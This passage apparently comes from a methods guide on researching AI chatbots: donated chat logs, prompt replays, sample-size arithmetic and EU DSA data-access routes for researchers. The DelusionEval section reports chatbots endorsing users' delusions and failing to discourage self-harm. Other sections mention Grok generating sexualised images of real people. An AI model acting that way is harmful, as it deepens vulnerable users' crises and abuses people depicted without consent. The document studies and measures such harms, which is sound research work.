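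WildChat is also a poor guide to long-term use. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation. Even a sample of its heaviest users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 among the donors. People know in advance that WildChat will share what they type, so they may hold back. Donors typed most of their messages before they heard of the study, which is a major advantage of donated records.

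### Replaying donated prompts

Researchers can fill part of the gap by resending donated prompts to a chatbot under controlled conditions. Amani and colleagues took the opening messages of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, 500 that had triggered a web search and 500 that hadn't. They excluded messages containing personal information and sent the rest to a model from each company through its API. The first column of figures in the table is calculated from the study's counts of turns.

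| Company's chatbot | Turns with a web search in the donated logs | Replayed prompts that triggered a search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1% | 14% |
| Claude | 2.6% | 83% |
| Grok | 5.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 4.8% | 58% |

The percentages in the two columns aren't comparable, because half of the replayed prompts had led to a search before, and some of the logs date from when chatbots rarely searched. But Claude searched least often in the logs and most often in the replay, where every model got the same questions. Someone with only the logs might conclude that Claude tends not to search, when its users may have asked for things that didn't need a search.

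The researchers used a similar test to study system prompts, swapping the search instructions of two OpenAI models. The model o4-mini searched for 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 searches to 169 with o4-mini's instructions. The instructions matter, but the models account for more of the difference. This conclusion assumes that the system prompts people had published online were genuine.

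A replay through the API doesn't reproduce the product that people use. The share of retrieved pages that Grok cited rose from 1.8% in the donated logs to 25.5% in the replay. ChatGPT had originally run a search for 500 of the 1,000 prompts, but GPT-5.3-chat ran one for only 140 in the replay. The newer model, the different instructions or the lack of earlier conversations could each be responsible. Removing prompts with personal information protects privacy, but it also removes many of the conversations that matter most for health.

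Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed much more sensitive conversations. They took 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. For each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and collected its reply. They left these replies out of later tests, so every model responded to the same conversations.

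In the original logs, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies in the relevant conversations showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the rate was only 50.3%. The rate for GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, was 15.6%, which is about 71 percentage points below the original logs but only about 35 below the GPT-4o rerun.

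The researchers had expected this drop because they had picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply half the time, more or less at random. If researchers select only the conversations where it did, the logs will show 100% harmful replies and a rerun will show about 50%, even though the model hasn't changed. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the rerun, which gives an improvement of about 35 points. That is still large, but it is half the improvement measured against the original logs. Anyone who replays worrying conversations should rerun the original model too, if the company still offers it.

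The replays also showed that long histories matter. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the selected stretch, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A tester who opens a new chat and types one worrying message would miss this increase. But even a long replay is limited, because the real user might have reacted differently to the new model's first reply and never sent the later messages.

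Our researcher could use a replay to study what ChatGPT would say to different people. She could take a donated message about chest pain, change only the user's stated age or sex, and send each version fifty times in new chats. If ChatGPT recommends a doctor in 48 of 50 replies to 60-year-old men and 35 of 50 replies to 60-year-old women, she has found a difference she couldn't have found in any single log. She would need donors' consent to send their words back to an AI company, and the result would apply only to the model she tested.

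### What the sample size means

Suppose our researcher finds that ChatGPT never told any of 300 donors to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If a share *p* of all users have such a reply in their history, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of people sampled approximates this bound.

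One percent of 700 million weekly users is 7 million people. She would need about 30,000 donors to lower the bound to one user in 10,000. The bound also assumes that she would notice the reply if it were there. In the companion chatbot study, the AI model that labelled replies identified only about a third of those in which the chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. If her labels were that poor and each affected user had only one such reply, the bound would be about 3%.

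A researcher can't use the number of conversations as the sample size in place of the number of people, because conversations from the same person tend to be alike. Someone with diabetes may ask about it a hundred times. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of conversations per person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than conversations from different people) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would provide the same information.

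The four-country study has 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, or about 162 each. If the correlation between conversations from the same user (*ρ*) is 0.05, which is an assumption and not a figure from the study, the design effect is about 9, and the conversations carry as much information as about 22,400 independent ones. With a *ρ* of 0.3, which might suit a topic that a few people keep returning to, that number falls to about 4,100. Adding more people would help much more than collecting longer histories, because with a *ρ* of 0.05, even endless histories from the same 1,252 people would be worth no more than about 25,000 independent conversations.

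Unequal histories lower the figure further, because a few heavy users account for a large share of the total. A common correction replaces *m* with the mean plus the ratio of the variance to the mean. Donors to *Bowling with ChatGPT* had a mean of 461 conversations and a standard deviation of 531. With *ρ* again at 0.05, their 138,231 conversations would carry as much information as about 5,800 independent ones if everyone had donated the same number, but only about 2,500 given the actual spread.

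Researchers can deal with both problems by resampling whole users instead of single conversations when they estimate uncertainty. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this for differences between men and women and between age groups. At first, 21 differences seemed distinguishable from zero, but only four remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

This arithmetic does not account for selection bias. Suppose 20% of donated conversations in a sample like the four-country one have some feature. With the equivalent of 22,400 independent conversations, the 95% margin of error is about half a percentage point. But suppose also that only 27% of the people invited had donated, as in the study of AI use in surveys, and that the share among those who refused was 30%. If everyone had a similar number of conversations, the share across everyone invited would be about 27%,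 far outside the margin of error. Collecting ten times as many donations in the same way would narrow the margin without reducing the bias.

If our researcher knows nothing about the people who refused, she can only say that the share for everyone she invited is between 5% and 78%, because the feature could appear in none of the refusers' conversations or in all of them. Most of that range is implausible, and a short survey of people who refuse would help her narrow it.

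## Getting public platform data and moderation records

Researchers don't need donors to study what an AI system does in public. When an X user tags Grok in a post, for example, Grok replies with a public post, which includes any image it has made. A researcher who wants to know how often those images are sexualised pictures of real people can't go through them one at a time, so she needs to collect the posts in bulk. Article 40(12) of the DSA gives her a right to such data from any designated service.

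### Who qualifies

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers public data. The decision is the best guide to how the Commission interprets the conditions on independence, funding, data security and necessity. Republicans on a US congressional committee published a partly redacted copy in January 2026.

In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) go through the Commission's decision to fine X. They aren't neutral, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X on non-consensual sexualisation. But they mostly report the Commission's own reasoning, and the Commission rejected several of X's grounds for refusing access.

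- Affiliation. A platform can't refuse someone only because they don't belong to an institution.
- Location. Researchers can live outside the EU, and X has to make sure that any transfer of data abroad complies with the GDPR.
- Cost. X had steered rejected applicants towards its paid API. The access it gave researchers was equivalent to a tier that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. The Commission found that charging researchers, particularly without a dedicated alternative, unlawfully restricts their access.
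- Topic. X wanted research to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU, and about its own systems rather than what people did with them. The Commission accepts studies of how people use a platform, and studies that include other parts of the world where this helps to explain a risk in the EU.

Our researcher's topic fits easily, because gender-based violence and illegal content are both on the DSA's list of systemic risks. She should still explain why she needs each type of data, why she chose the period she did, who will be able to open the files, and when she will delete them. Some of the images may be illegal to possess, especially if they show children, so before she collects anything she needs legal advice on what she can store.

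A researcher doesn't need a Digital Services Coordinator's approval to get these posts, because they are already public. The platform must provide them under the Digital Services Act "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. This should be much faster than going through a public authority, but in practice the company decides who is allowed to study it.

### Ways to collect the data

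According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, some platforms offer a searchable website, and others offer an API, a prepared dataset or permission to scrape. Some use a secure environment, where researchers analyse the data without taking it away. An API would suit the Grok study best, because the researcher could request every public reply from Grok's account over six months and the posts it was replying to.

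Some of these options are not much use to researchers. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* describes a system in which researchers upload a script containing their query and analysis. TikTok reviews the script and sends back only aggregated results. This protects users, but researchers can't read individual posts to check whether their software labelled them correctly. The Berlin non-profit Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that LinkedIn's application form doesn't specify which API researchers will get. The only public API that LinkedIn built to comply with regulation gives users their own data, so researchers can't use it to study other people's posts.

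The alternative is scraping, which means using software to collect what a website shows its visitors. Many platforms forbid it in their terms of service, and X has sued researchers over data collection. In its decision, the Commission says such a ban contradicts Article 40(12) when applied to researchers who qualify. Marsh and Seiling read it as allowing these researchers to scrape without asking first, since waiting for permission could cause undue delay. If X blocked the researcher's scraper, she would have to show that she qualifies and ask X to let her computer's address through.

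Scraping is still risky. The decision is addressed to X, which was challenging it in court in July 2026, so the EU courts could disagree with the Commission. A researcher with a small budget should probably apply for official access and get a lawyer's view on scraping in the meantime.

### Checking for missing posts

The data a researcher gets through official access may leave out some of what the public could see. She can test this by scraping a sample of posts as they appear and then looking for them in the official data. Karnam and colleagues checked data exports in much the same way.

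In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe how they tested Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API. They ran automated accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German election, and recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed those accounts. They then searched the two research tools for those posts.

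On Instagram, 49.35% of the posts were unavailable because their accounts had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts had become inaccessible within weeks, often because they broke TikTok's rules, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. New posts could take up to four days to reach the research tools, so stories and live streams that vanish after a day never appeared in them.

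Information about each post was missing too. TikTok sends 186 data fields to a user's browser but gives researchers 32, and Instagram sends 236 but gives researchers 100. The missing fields include moderation labels, signs that a platform has reduced a post's reach, and labels for AI-generated content, though many of the others may be technical details that nobody needs. Without the AI labels, a researcher studying AI images on either platform has to identify them herself, which is increasingly hard.

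Platforms have a reason to leave out some posts. If a teenager deletes an embarrassing video, it is fair that researchers can no longer download it. That reason is weaker for a post that millions of people saw before the platform removed it for breaking the rules, and it doesn't apply to a public post whose author has few followers.

Missing posts matter most when they differ from the rest. In an invented example, our researcher scrapes 1,000 of Grok's image replies on the day they appear and finds that 100 (10%) are sexualised pictures of real people. A month later, the API returns 700 of the 1,000 replies (70%) but only 20 of the 100 sexualised pictures (20%), so anyone relying on it would put the rate at about 3%. She should therefore calculate coverage separately for each kind of post and collect the data as close to real time as she can.

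### How many applications succeed

According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, Snap's application form has 8 questions and Meta's has 55, including questions about the applicant's phone number and date of birth. The date of birth seems irrelevant to the legal conditions.

Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, noted that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. The figures come from a March 2026 talk by the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German project that Seiling coordinates.

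The TikTok figure matches one the company published. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives acceptance rates from reports that TikTok and YouTube file under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. It also gives decision times from the Collaboratory's tracker, to which researchers voluntarily submit their experiences. *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* (Too Long Didn't Read, August 2026) has a more recent count from the tracker.

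| | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the second half of 2024, according to the company | 34% | 33% | No figure |
| Accepted in the first half of 2025, according to the company | 76% | 61% | No figure |
| Tracker's count, August 2026 | 11 of 13 approved | No figure | 11 of 23 rejected |
| Average time to a decision, from the tracker | 32 days (13 cases) | 13 days (3 cases) | 69 days (17 cases) |

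The X figure is harder to confirm, because X had rejected 11 of 23 applications, just under half. The other 12 may have been undecided rather than approved. Of the 46 applications in the tracker, 20 were approved and 14 rejected, leaving 12 undecided. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, wrote in July that X had not given direct access to any applicant in the tracker. If that was still true in August, all 12 undecided applications were to X, and X had rejected every application it had decided.

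The only official figure for X is an acceptance rate of 4.7% for May 2024, given in the Commission's decision. Some later articles present this one-month figure as X's general rate.

These numbers are too small and too selective to rank platforms precisely. Even if the 13 TikTok applications were a random sample, 11 approvals would be compatible with a true approval rate from about 55% to 98%. Seiling thinks the real rejection rate is probably higher than the tracker's, since reporting is voluntary. But the difference between X and TikTok is large enough that it almost certainly isn't due to chance.

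Researchers whose applications are approved may still get poor data. TikTok approves most applicants, but its Research API lacked many of the posts that Bekavac and Palmieri had seen.

### What enforcement has achieved

X's low acceptance rate is less surprising given how little it had prepared. For five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none, according to Marsh and Seiling. It later told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions but often took more than a month to reply.

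After the fine, X had to propose an action plan. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 16 July, says that X will provide free access, speed up its screening and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping public data. The board of national coordinators had advised that the plan as a whole was insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit.

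The plan deals with the application process much better than with the data. X promised "appropriate volumes of data", but Bekavac and Palmieri point out that nobody has defined the phrase. They also note that X can still block scrapers by technical means after lifting a contractual ban on scraping. They want the auditor to compare the data from X's API with what users see. This seems right, because checking only that X has a new application form would not show whether posts are missing from the data.

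The Commission has made less progress with Meta and TikTok. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The case against Meta also concerned how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Meta's commitments on both points became binding on 30 November 2026, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* doesn't mention researchers. The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on researcher access for either company.

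Researchers can complain to a coordinator or to the Commission if a platform refuses their request. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency warns that the Commission won't give an opinion on individual cases, though it uses complaints to look for systematic breaches. A complaint is therefore worth sending but is unlikely to produce the data in time for the study.

### Suing for access

Democracy Reporting International has shown that researchers can also go to court. Its first case, in Berlin, concerned X data about a German election. Heise's *Data access for researchers* reports that the court issued an injunction against X, then lifted it after a hearing in May 2025. The judges accepted that the group could rely on the DSA but didn't think the matter was urgent enough, because the group had waited too long to sue.

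The group moved faster the second time. On 5 November 2025 it asked X for public data on the Hungarian election due in April 2026. X refused on 12 December, and the group went to court five days later. The regional court ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction, but on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin overturned that ruling and ordered X to provide access through its API until 30 June, with no limit on volume.

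Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the ruling matters because it treats access as a right that researchers hold themselves and can enforce where they work, so they don't have to sue in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that the group was an activist organisation with political objectives. The three work for the group and for the association that supported its case. In their article, from March, they don't say whether X then handed over the data.

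Other courts, in Germany or elsewhere in the EU, don't have to follow the ruling. An election also makes it easy to show urgency. Our researcher has no such deadline, so a judge might tell her to bring an ordinary lawsuit, which could outlast her grant. If she wants an injunction, she should set X clear deadlines and sue within a month or so of a refusal, because German courts tend to see a wait of more than one or two months as a sign that the case isn't urgent.

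### Studying automated moderation

Researchers can use the DSA Transparency Database without applying for access or suing. Article 24 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small ones, to send the Commission a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the database has a dashboard, an API for research and open-source software for larger analyses.

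These are the most useful fields for studying automation.

| Field | What the platform enters | What a researcher can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal, reduced visibility, loss of payments or a suspended account | Comparing how severe the measures are |
| Ground and category | Whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's rules, and the type of problem | Selecting a topic, such as self-harm |
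| Source | A user's report, a specialist "trusted flagger" or the platform's own search | Finding out who noticed the content |
| Automated detection | Yes or no | Calculating how much of the content software found |
| Automated decision | Fully, partly or not automated | Calculating how often no person was involved |
| Dates | When the content appeared and when the restriction began | Measuring how quickly the platform acted |

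A researcher could select every restriction that five platforms imposed for self-harm content in one month, then compare the platforms by their share of fully automated decisions and their typical delay. Before comparing, she should check what each platform means by "partly automated".

Two studies analysed the database's first months, in autumn 2023. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from two months. Platforms reported that software had found and decided most of the cases, but X reported using no automation. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million records from eight social media platforms with the companies' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all for X.

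The gap between TikTok and X could mean that TikTok had more content that broke its rules, that it was stricter, or that X reported fewer of its decisions. The database alone can't show which explanation is right, because platforms write their own entries and the entries cover only restrictions that took place. A post that a platform wrongly leaves up has no entry.

The entries don't provide an error rate either. In an invented example, two platforms each report 8,000 automatic removals.

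| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts on the platform | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Posts removed, as shown in the database | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Removed posts that were harmful | 7,600 | 4,000 |
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 400 | 4,000 |
| Harmful posts left up | 2,400 | 96,000 |

Platforms A and B look the same in the database, even though half of B's removals are mistakes and it misses 96% of the harmful posts, while A does far better on both counts.

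Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate in their transparency reports. These figures are helpful, but the company decides what counts as an error. Researchers can estimate the error rate independently by collecting a random sample of public posts, labelling them by hand and checking a week later which are still there. This gives a reasonable estimate of the harmful posts left up. It is less reliable for wrongful removals, because some users delete their own posts, and the database entries don't include the post itself, which makes it hard to match a missing post to an entry.

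The database is especially weak on generative AI. It should have an entry when X removes an image made by Grok, but not when Grok refuses to make one, because X has probably not restricted any content in that case. ChatGPT may not appear in the database, because the duty to submit statements applies to online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

### What is public on a chatbot

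The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible" data. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that it should include everything a platform recommends to users and the data it sends to their devices. This definition works well for a social media feed, where one post may reach millions of people. A chatbot usually writes each reply for one person, so even a broad definition leaves most conversations private. Nobody has yet tested how Article 40(12) applies to ChatGPT.

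Researchers could collect chatbot conversations that users share through a link. Anyone with the link can read the conversation, but it may not be publicly listed, and many people who send a link to a friend don't expect researchers to read it. A shared conversation posted on an open website is more clearly public. Either way, people mostly share replies that are funny, impressive or shocking, so a collection of them can show what a chatbot has said but not how often it says such things.

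The web pages that ChatGPT cites are a better subject. A researcher could ask it the same 200 health questions every week and record which sites it links to. OpenAI could argue that a reply isn't accessible data until someone requests it. She could answer that any member of the public can get such a reply, just as they can get search results. If she is right, the Commission's reasoning about X suggests that OpenAI couldn't use its terms of service to forbid her from automating the questions. Her results would still cover only her 200 questions, not the ones real users ask.

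Public bots such as Grok are the easiest case because their replies are ordinary posts on a designated platform. The researcher can see both the request and the answer, so she can calculate how often Grok complied when someone asked for a sexualised image. But people may ask for different things when they know that others are watching, and she can't see images that users made in private. Some chatbot services also have public directories of user-created bots, which would show her how a bot is described but not what it said to anyone.

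Advertising is the one area with a clear rule. Under Article 39 of the DSA, a very large platform or search engine that shows advertisements must keep a searchable public repository of them until a year after they last appeared. The repository must include each advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached in each EU country. If ChatGPT shows advertisements in the EU, researchers could use its repository to see whether gambling companies were targeting young adults, for example. They couldn't see which conversation prompted an advertisement, which is probably what they would most like to know.

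### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of Article 40(12). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create a framework for access to data on online safety "if it chooses to do so", according to *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, a report by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The report sets out options for such a framework, but the government has not yet created one.

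*Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises three recommendations that an independent taskforce made in September 2026: clearer legal guidance on scraping in the public interest, a more standard process for data donation, and a new statutory body to mediate between researchers and platforms. That body could accredit researchers and manage secure access, roughly combining the roles of an EU coordinator and a data archive.

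The three proposals would take very different amounts of time. Boutopoulou, the taskforce report's lead author, says in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that regulators could improve their guidance on scraping soon, while a law protecting researchers who scrape would take longer. The new body would need decisions on its funding, governance and technical design before it could open. It might eventually avoid a weakness of Article 40(12), because an independent body, rather than the platform, would decide who counts as a researcher.

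Until then, a researcher in Leeds can apply to X for data under the EU's rules, because her location doesn't matter. Her study has to contribute to understanding risks in the EU, so she can't use this route to study only Grok's images of British women. She can include British posts as a comparison if she can explain why the EU part of the study needs them.

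## Applying for a platform's internal data as a vetted researcher

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often ChatGPT gives harmful replies to people who say they are thinking about suicide. She can't measure this well from public data or donated chats, but OpenAI holds the conversations and probably a record of which ones its safety filters flagged. Article 40(4) of the DSA lets her apply for both, across all users, once OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027. In principle this is the most powerful route an outsider has, but coordinators don't seem to have approved any applications as of mid-September 2026.

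The DSA describes the procedure only briefly. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's regulation of July 2025, known as the delegated act.

### Who can apply

Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, the Irish coordinator's answers to common questions, gives seven conditions. An applicant must:

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent from commercial interests;
3. disclose who is funding the research;
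4. show that they can protect the data and keep it confidential;
5. show that they need this data for this period, and that the request is proportionate;
6. use the data to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures the platform takes against them;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Civil society groups can count as research organisations if they do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. A freelance journalist can't become a vetted researcher without joining a research organisation. Everyone on the team has to meet the conditions. The independence condition is stricter than many academics will expect, because disclosing a commercial interest isn't enough. Someone with an OpenAI grant should ask the coordinator about it before writing the rest of the application. Every coordinator must have a contact point for such questions.

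The sixth condition affects how the researcher words her question. "Is ChatGPT bad for mental health?" is too broad to justify asking for any particular data. She could ask instead whether ChatGPT encourages self-harm or fails to suggest help when users express suicidal thoughts, and whether OpenAI's safety filters reduce either problem. Her question would concern one risk on the DSA's list, harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and one measure against it.

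### Describing data you can't see

Applicants have to describe the data they want, including its format and scope, without having seen it. To help them, platforms must publish a catalogue that describes their data and suggests how researchers could access it. The catalogue should include data on the risks the platform identified in its yearly risk assessment. It doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can ask for data that isn't in it.

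So far the catalogues aren't much help. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, who found them underdeveloped and superficial. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compares several. Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and APIs, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu provided tables that favoured numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and moderation documents. A researcher could point to Zalando's catalogue if another platform claimed that such records were too sensitive even to list.

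Our researcher can also use the other routes to find out what to ask for. Her own ChatGPT export would show how OpenAI structures a conversation. A written access request might reveal whether OpenAI keeps safety flags and what it calls them. Weller suggests working out what a platform must be doing internally, such as profiling users or flagging problematic content, and then asking for the records this would create.

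If a researcher could get the data elsewhere, she has to explain why the other source isn't good enough. Under the delegated act, she can cite poor quality, unreliability or an unsuitable format. Our researcher could say that donated chats exist but people in crisis are probably missing from them.

### The security plan

Applicants must identify what could go wrong with the data and explain how they would prevent it. They can support this plan with a commitment letter from their university confirming that the team can use its secure systems. According to Weller, they also need to follow ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security. Few researchers could write this part of the application without help from their university's security staff.

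If the data is personal, the application also needs a legal basis under the GDPR. The delegated act refers to public interest or legitimate interests rather than users' consent, which is the biggest difference from data donation. Coimisiún na Meán recommends a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people the data describes, even where the GDPR doesn't clearly require one.

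The coordinator decides how the researcher gets access. The platform might send her the files, or she might have to work in a secure environment. Whoever runs that environment must log her activity and give her enough computing power for the project. If she is requesting conversations about suicide, she should probably propose such an environment herself, since a coordinator is unlikely to let the text leave one.

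### From the portal to the data

Researchers apply through the Commission's DSA Data Access Portal, with a separate application for each platform. They can send it to the coordinator in the country where their institution is based or to the one where the platform is established, which for OpenAI should be Ireland. The Irish coordinator expects many applications, so it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinator. However, the home coordinator only gives an initial opinion, and the Irish coordinator makes the decision. The Irish coordinator reads documents only in English or Irish.

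| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator where the platform is established | 80 working days from submission, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for an amendment to the reasoned request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days |
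| Finish the mediation | Platform and coordinator | 40 working days |
| Give access | Platform | The date in the reasoned request |

If every step took as long as the rules allow, the process would last almost eight months, not counting extensions or public holidays. Mediation is voluntary for the coordinator, and the platform pays for it. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision on the amendment stands. Either side can still go to court, which could add much more time.

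The reasoned request also fixes the end date and the purpose of the research. A team that needs more time, a new member or a second study using the same data has to apply again. There is no limit on team size, so it makes sense to include anyone who may need the data, such as a doctoral student who starts next autumn. Vetted researchers can't share the data with peer reviewers either, so a journal would have to judge the paper without it.

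### What a platform can object to

A platform has two grounds for requesting an amendment, and it has to propose an alternative way to meet the request.

The first ground is that the platform doesn't have access to the data. It may never have collected the data, or may be unable to read it because of encryption. The coordinator has to consider whether the platform has shown that it lacks access, and whether that is permanent.

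The second is that giving access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The coordinator then considers how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already deal with it. According to the delegated act, commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal. If OpenAI said its filter settings were secret, the coordinator could require the researcher to view them in a secure environment.

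Users' privacy isn't a separate ground. The coordinator is supposed to deal with it earlier, when it assesses the security plan and chooses the form of access.

A platform may also think that the researcher isn't entitled to any data. The law firm Matheson says the platform may then have to challenge the reasoned request through the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act, which have tight deadlines. Matheson also points out that the Irish coordinator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

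### How a TikTok application failed

Goanta and Iamnitchi give the best account of an actual application in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost.

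The team asked for public data that was hard to get through TikTok's faulty API, such as posts with certain hashtags. It also asked for internal data, including posts that users had reported, shares that TikTok had tracked outside the platform, and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The two it met must have been those on funding and systemic risk, so the problem was how the team had prepared the application rather than what they wanted to study.

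Goanta and Iamnitchi explain the first fault in the table and say less about the others, so most of the remedies are based on the delegated act and the Irish coordinator's advice.

| What the application lacked | What could have avoided the problem |
|---|---|
| Proof of vetted researcher status | Proof of employment in English or Irish. The team had sent documents in a language that wasn't official in Ireland |
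| Enough detail on independence from commercial interests | A signed declaration from each person about this project, covering grants, consulting work and shares |
| Proof of adequate security and confidentiality | A plan written for this data with both universities' security and data protection officers, plus a commitment letter from each university |
| Justification for the data and time frames | A reason for each type of data and for the start and end dates, and test results showing which public posts TikTok's API had missed |
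| An explanation of what the team would publish, given data protection concerns | A list of planned results, such as weekly totals, and a rule for when the team would name an account |

Two members of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, and the team's security plans followed standards that had won it research grants. The team concluded that it had treated a legal procedure too much like a grant application. An authority whose decision could end up in court has less freedom than a funding panel to overlook a document in the wrong language.

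Some of the faults might have been easier to avoid a few months later. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish coordinator's new guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after the rejection. Goanta and Iamnitchi say they applied too soon and advise others to wait until they are fully prepared, since weak applications also take up the coordinator's time. They are right about preparation, but waiting almost four months to learn that a document needed translating still seems wasteful. Coordinators may have become more helpful since then. By September, according to Weller, they were going through several rounds with researchers before considering approval.

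### Earlier attempts and the totals so far

Language had already caused problems in 2024. Between March and June that year, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux sent 27 requests, one to each EU country's coordinator, which they describe in *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (2025). Six concerned platforms established in different countries, such as YouTube in Ireland and Zalando in Germany. The other 21 concerned Wikipedia, which had no establishment in the EU. All the requests asked for data on how the platform moderated illegal content, and included proof of employment and a data management plan that the university's data protection officer had approved.

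None of them produced meaningful data. Authorities repeatedly delayed the process, and one claimed that accepting a request in a foreign language would break its country's procedural law. The delegated act didn't exist yet, so the study doesn't show how coordinators treat applications now, but it is a warning that national procedures can differ even under the same EU law. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024) had run its own pilot from October 2023 and expected everyone involved to have a lot to learn.

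There are now many more applications. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives a total of 49 by 19 May 2026. Most were about social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a total of 77 by the start of July. The rate rose from about seven applications a month to about twenty.

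But Weller said on 16 September that coordinators had not approved any of them. By then, the 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications received by 19 May. Unless the applicant had withdrawn, coordinators must have rejected each application, extended its deadline or missed it. The number in each group isn't known, and the TikTok case is the only rejection with a detailed public account.

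No approval since then seems to be public. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national coordinators together, doesn't mention vetted access in the summary of its 19 November meeting. Anyone can check for new approvals on the portal, because coordinators must publish an overview of each reasoned request there. The Irish coordinator also publishes a monthly newsletter on its work in this area.

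Zero approvals after a year is a poor result. Coordinators may be too strict, researchers may still be learning to write good applications, or both. The first approvals will be only a partial test, since a platform can still ask for changes before it provides any data.

### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch's request for Google data, sent to the German coordinator in October 2025, is probably the most relevant so far for studying AI. The group had already tried on 17 February 2024, when it requested data on the use of chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections, but the procedure wasn't ready then.

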